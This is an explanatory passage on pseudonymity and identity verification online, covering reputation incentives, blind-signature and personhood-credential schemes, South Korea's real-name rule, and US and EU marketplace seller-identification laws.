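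Some frauds are also too large for a record to deter. The seller who lost $300 by starting again would hardly hesitate to take $100,000 in deposits for cars that do not exist. If buyers know the seller's legal name, a court can add a much larger penalty. But if only one such fraud in ten leads to a conviction, the sentence has to seem worse to the seller than losing about $1 million to deter the fraud. Prison may be enough, but an order to repay money the seller has already spent is not, so knowing the name protects buyers mainly where the police will act on it.

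A legal name also gives buyers leverage over a seller who is about to retire and has no future sales to lose, because the buyers can still sue after the account has closed.

### The case for pseudonyms

Friedman and Resnick defend pseudonyms even though they calculated the losses that replaceable ones cause. They argue that online support groups for people with AIDS could not function if members feared that people they knew would find out. Whistleblowers and political dissidents also need to speak without being identified in the rest of their lives. Requiring real names may make a forum somewhat more civil, but it may also let the police identify a dissident and imprison them for years.

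Identity checks also exclude some people. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. In *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, Ford and Strauss (2008) add that some people have no phone, home address or citizenship, while others have several of each. A passport check therefore excludes stateless people and lets someone with two passports pass twice.

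Fraudsters may get round an identity check cheaply. They can buy photographs of strangers holding up passports, and AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone with a driving licence. Suppose a check takes $2 worth of each honest user's time, and a fraudster pays $20 for each false pass. On a site with a million members, the check would take $2 million worth of their time, and a fraudster would pay $20,000 to create 1,000 fake accounts.

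### South Korea's identity rule

South Korea tried compulsory identity checks nationwide, first on election sites and then on large websites, eventually including those with an average of 100,000 daily users. People had to prove who they were before posting, for example with their state-issued resident registration number. They could still post under a nickname, but the site had to keep the verification data until six months after a post came down.

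The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012. According to *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026, *Journal of Institutional Economics*), people commented less under the rule and had reason to move to foreign sites it did not cover, and there was no convincing evidence that malicious posts had fallen by much. The court accepted the rule's aim but pointed to less intrusive tools, such as deleting posts and tracing offenders afterwards. The stored data was also a risk. In 2011, attackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people.

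The Korean rule made posters easier to trace but gave readers no record to judge them by. Someone who insulted a stranger lost nothing unless the victim complained and the authorities pursued the case. The episode is therefore better evidence about the threat of being traced than about identity checks that support a reputation system.

Makridis also cites research on newspaper comment sections, which found more incivility where people commented anonymously. But regular commenters using pseudonyms were more civil than occasional commenters, which suggests that keeping the same name may matter more than using a legal one. People chose where and how often to comment, so some of the difference may come from the kind of people they were.

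### One identifier for each person

A community can check that each person has only one account without learning whose account it is. Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to do this in 2001. A trusted issuer gives each person at most one pseudonym, a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*, for each *arena*, such as an auction site or a group of support forums. People may still join under ordinary names, but everyone can see that those names are not certified.

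When names can be certified, players in Friedman and Resnick's game defect against every uncertified name. Among certified names, the mild rule for permanent names works again, so newcomers are trusted and a cheat is punished for one period, which is better for the cheat than returning under an uncertified name. Because newcomers are trusted from the start, the average payoff rises from about 0.947 to 1, apart from mistakes, when a tenth of the players leave each period. A free certificate also avoids the problem with entry fees, which could not both admit the poor and deter the rich.

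The certificate is voluntary only in theory, because members treat uncertified names so badly that everyone who can get a certificate will, and anyone who can't has little reason to join. Full cooperation therefore depends on an issuer that can recognise everybody, including people without documents.

Somebody also has to decide how much each arena covers. If all online auctions form one arena, a bad record follows a seller to every auction site. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a seller of sex toys may not want to sell children's toys under the same name.

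### The carbon-paper envelope

An issuer with a list of who holds which identifier could leak it or hand it to the police. Friedman and Resnick avoid the list by using a *blind signature*, which lets someone sign a message without seeing it. They compare it to signing a sealed envelope:

1. Alice writes a new identifier on a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. She signs the outside with her real name.
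2. The issuer checks her signature, confirms that she has not asked before, and signs the outside too. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter.
3. Alice opens the returned envelope and shows the signed letter to the community.

The issuer knows that Alice has an identifier but not which one is hers. Other members can be sure that its holder has no other identifier in that arena without knowing who the holder is.

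On a computer, multiplication replaces the envelope. In this example, which uses the RSA signature method with tiny numbers, every result is the remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, which gives back the original number.

Suppose Alice's identifier is 5. She picks a random number, 2, and multiplies 5 by its cube to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The issuer signs the 7 by raising it to the secret power, which is also 7, and returns the remainder, 28. Alice divides 28 by her random number and gets 14. Cubing 14 gives 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so she now has a valid signature on an identifier that the issuer never saw. The issuer can't work out the identifier from the 7, because an identifier of 13 and a random number of 4 would also have produced it. Real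 systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, since anyone could work out the secret power from a number as small as 33.

The issuer may still guess the holder from the timing. If Alice asks for a certificate at noon and a new identifier appears in the forum at five past, it is probably hers. Friedman and Resnick suggest waiting a random length of time before using the certificate, but this works only if other people are requesting certificates too. A wait of up to 30 days hides Alice among about 30,000 people if the issuer gets 1,000 requests a day, but among only about four if it gets one a week.

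### Pseudonym parties

Friedman and Resnick's issuer has to know each applicant's legal identity. Ford and Strauss proposed relying on physical presence instead, since a person can be in only one place at a time. On one day each year, local groups would hold *pseudonym parties*. Each attendee would get a certificate and a hand stamp that took a few days to wear off, so nobody could collect a second certificate at another party. Nobody would have to show identification.

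The certificate is a login for a server that the organisers run. Its holder can use it to open one account on each participating site. The server records which accounts belong to the same certificate but not the holder's name. With blind signatures, the issuer instead knows the holders' names but not their accounts.

A ban lasts only until the holder gets a new certificate at the next party. If the established seller who earned 25 a sale makes 100 sales a year, a ban the day after a party costs 2,500 in lost sales plus 300 to rebuild a record, while a ban the day before the next party costs only the 300. Dishonest sellers would therefore wait until the end of the year to cheat, and sites would have to be careful with large orders in the last few weeks.

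Ford and Strauss expected the parties to cost about as much per person as elections, then typically $1 to $3 in developed countries. They left open how to handle people who are ill on the day, and whether anyone could stop a rich person from paying others to attend and hand over their certificates. Dishonest organisers could also print extra certificates, so groups would have to inspect one another.

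### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, describe a more general version. A *personhood credential* shows that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. Each issuer gives a person at most one. The holder has a different pseudonym on each site, and the sites and the issuer can't link these pseudonyms even if they cooperate. To open an account, the holder uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything more. The site learns only that the holder has a valid credential that nobody has used there before.

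Friedman and Resnick thought each arena would need a single issuer of identifiers, because rival issuers would have to share lists of who already had one. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that no single issuer can control who takes part. If a site accepts four issuers, one person can open up to four accounts. That limit stops anyone from running a large number of bots, but it doesn't stop people from voting more than once in a poll.

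| | Once-in-a-lifetime identifier | Pseudonym party | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the issuer prevents duplicates | Checks legal identity | Stamps hands on the day | Varies, for example by tax number or biometrics |
| Identifiers per person | One per arena | One per site each year | One per site from each issuer |
| Can the issuer link a person's accounts? | No | Yes, but it has no name for them | No |
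| How long a ban can last | For life | Up to a year | Depends on when credentials expire and how many issuers the site accepts |

The systems in use are small or restricted to one region. Worldcoin, now called World, gives people a credential after scanning their irises. It announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, less than 0.1% of the world's population. Two similar systems are smaller: in 2022, Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members and Idena had several thousand. British Columbia's government issues a related credential to its residents. Adler and colleagues did not assess whether any of these systems meets both of their requirements. They disclose that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company behind Worldcoin, and say they endorse no particular system.

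The design assumes that AI systems cannot pass as people offline or break the cryptography. Whether the cryptography is secure depends on the method an issuer uses, so issuers need a quick way to replace every credential if someone breaks that method.

### Joining the check to a record

Makridis combines this kind of check with a reputation system and calls the result *verified pseudonymity*. An issuer privately confirms that someone is a unique person, and the public sees only a lasting pseudonym and its record.

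The paper's model compares the gain from cheating with the expected loss from starting again, as in the earlier seller example. If the lost standing is worth 300 and moderators catch half of offenders, a check that adds 1,000 to the cost of a new identity raises the expected loss from 150 to 650, ignoring the model's discount for delay. The check and the record therefore deter more together than either does alone, but neither deters anyone if moderators never catch offenders.

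The check also drives some people away. In the model, membership grows only if the drop in abuse is worth more to people than the trouble of verification. Suppose each member values a forum where every post is abusive 0.5 less than one with no abuse. A check that cuts the abusive share of posts from 20% to 10% is then worth 0.05 to each member, and the forum will shrink if the time and worry of verification outweigh that gain. Makridis has not tested the model on a real platform and recommends trials.

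Makridis would also have members pay for scarce attention, such as access to a large audience, separately from gaining votes on the rules. Voting power would grow with the square root of the tokens a member locks up, so 100 tokens would give 10 votes. Without an identity check, the member could split the 100 tokens among 100 accounts and cast 100 votes. An identity check would also let a site link many AI agents to the one person or firm that runs them.

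### Rented credentials and lost keys

People can pass an identity check honestly and then hand the account to someone else. Makridis wants reputation to be recorded in credentials that the holder can't transfer, sometimes called "soulbound tokens". This prevents a sale through the software, but the holder can still hand over a phone and its password. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if people can use a credential any number of times on one site. Limiting each person to one account per site leaves them only one to sell there.

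An identity check still helps honest newcomers even if people can pay to evade it. If a rented credential costs $20 and no attacker would spend more than $2,000, the influence limiter has to withstand only 100 fake accounts. The honest rater in the earlier example then reaches full influence after 11 correct ratings instead of 22.

Lost keys are harder to deal with when the issuer knows so little. If Alice loses the phone that holds her identifier, an issuer that used a blind signature can't tell which identifier to cancel. If it gives her a second one, anyone can get two by pretending to have lost a phone. If it refuses, Alice is shut out. Credentials that expire after a few months limit both problems but require more frequent checks. Makridis suggests letting friends the holder chose in advance vouch for a replacement, but warns that if recovery is too easy, people can use it to start again.

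### The power to exclude

An issuer can refuse people credentials or create them for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues note that a hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents, and readers might then dismiss the dissidents' unverified posts. Friedman and Resnick proposed auctioning the right to be the issuer and auditing the winner. Having several issuers gives people an alternative, but Makridis warns that one may come to dominate.

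Free pseudonyms also give people a rough form of appeal, because someone banned by mistake can open another account. When names are scarce, they can't easily do this, so the mistake lasts. If a site wrongly bans one member in 1,000 each year and never lets them back, about 2% of long-standing members will have lost their accounts after 20 years.

In theory, short punishments work when names are permanent, so such harsh penalties aren't needed. In Friedman and Resnick's game, four bad periods would deter a player from cheating even for a gain of 5. Makridis recommends penalties that increase in stages and sometimes expire, with reasons given and a right of appeal. A ban on one site should not normally follow a person to others.

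### Where the law requires a check

US and EU law both require marketplaces to identify some sellers, but at different points. The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, covers sellers of new goods who make at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue on a marketplace within 12 months. The marketplace then has ten days to collect the seller's bank, tax and contact details, and another ten to verify them. The National Law Review's *New FTC Guidance* explains that sellers must confirm the details every year. Once a seller's annual revenue on the site passes $20,000, buyers must generally be able to see a name and contact details.

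Below the threshold, buyers may have only the seller's record to rely on. The checks apply only to sellers who meet both conditions, so someone who sells 150 laptops at $2,000 each takes in $300,000 without reaching 200 sales. The sticker seller, who cheated a buyer after 100 small sales, would also fall well below the threshold. A larger seller could stay under it by splitting sales among several accounts, unless the marketplace links them.

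The FTC brought the first case under the Act against Temu, a marketplace that opened in the United States in 2022. Temu agreed to pay $2 million in September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Temu Agrees to $2M Civil Penalty and Injunction* (2025). The government alleged that Temu had not adequately disclosed details such as sellers' addresses and had not always given shoppers the required way to report suspicious activity. The payment equals the current maximum penalty for about 38 violations, at $53,088 each.

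Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied since February 2024, requires online marketplaces to check a business's identity before it makes its first sale. The marketplace must obtain the trader's name and contact details, a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent, payment account details and any trade register number. It must make its best efforts to confirm that these are reliable, and show buyers the name, contact details and register number. The rule exempts small marketplaces and does not cover private individuals selling their own belongings. In June 2025, the European Commission made a set of commitments by AliExpress binding, including better tracing of its traders.

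The European rule can catch a fraudulent business that would have vanished within weeks, while the American rule makes it easier for small sellers to start. Under both, buyers still rely on ratings to judge whether a seller ships on time.

Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins (2025), in *Governments Should Mandate Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms to Counter Deepfakes*, propose a similar threshold for speech. Accounts with a small audience would remain fully pseudonymous, while those with more reach would have to privately link a legal identity. A propagandist could stay below the threshold by spreading the same message across many small accounts, so the rule would also need a limit on accounts per person. It would also require dissidents to provide identity documents just when they had enough readers to worry a government.
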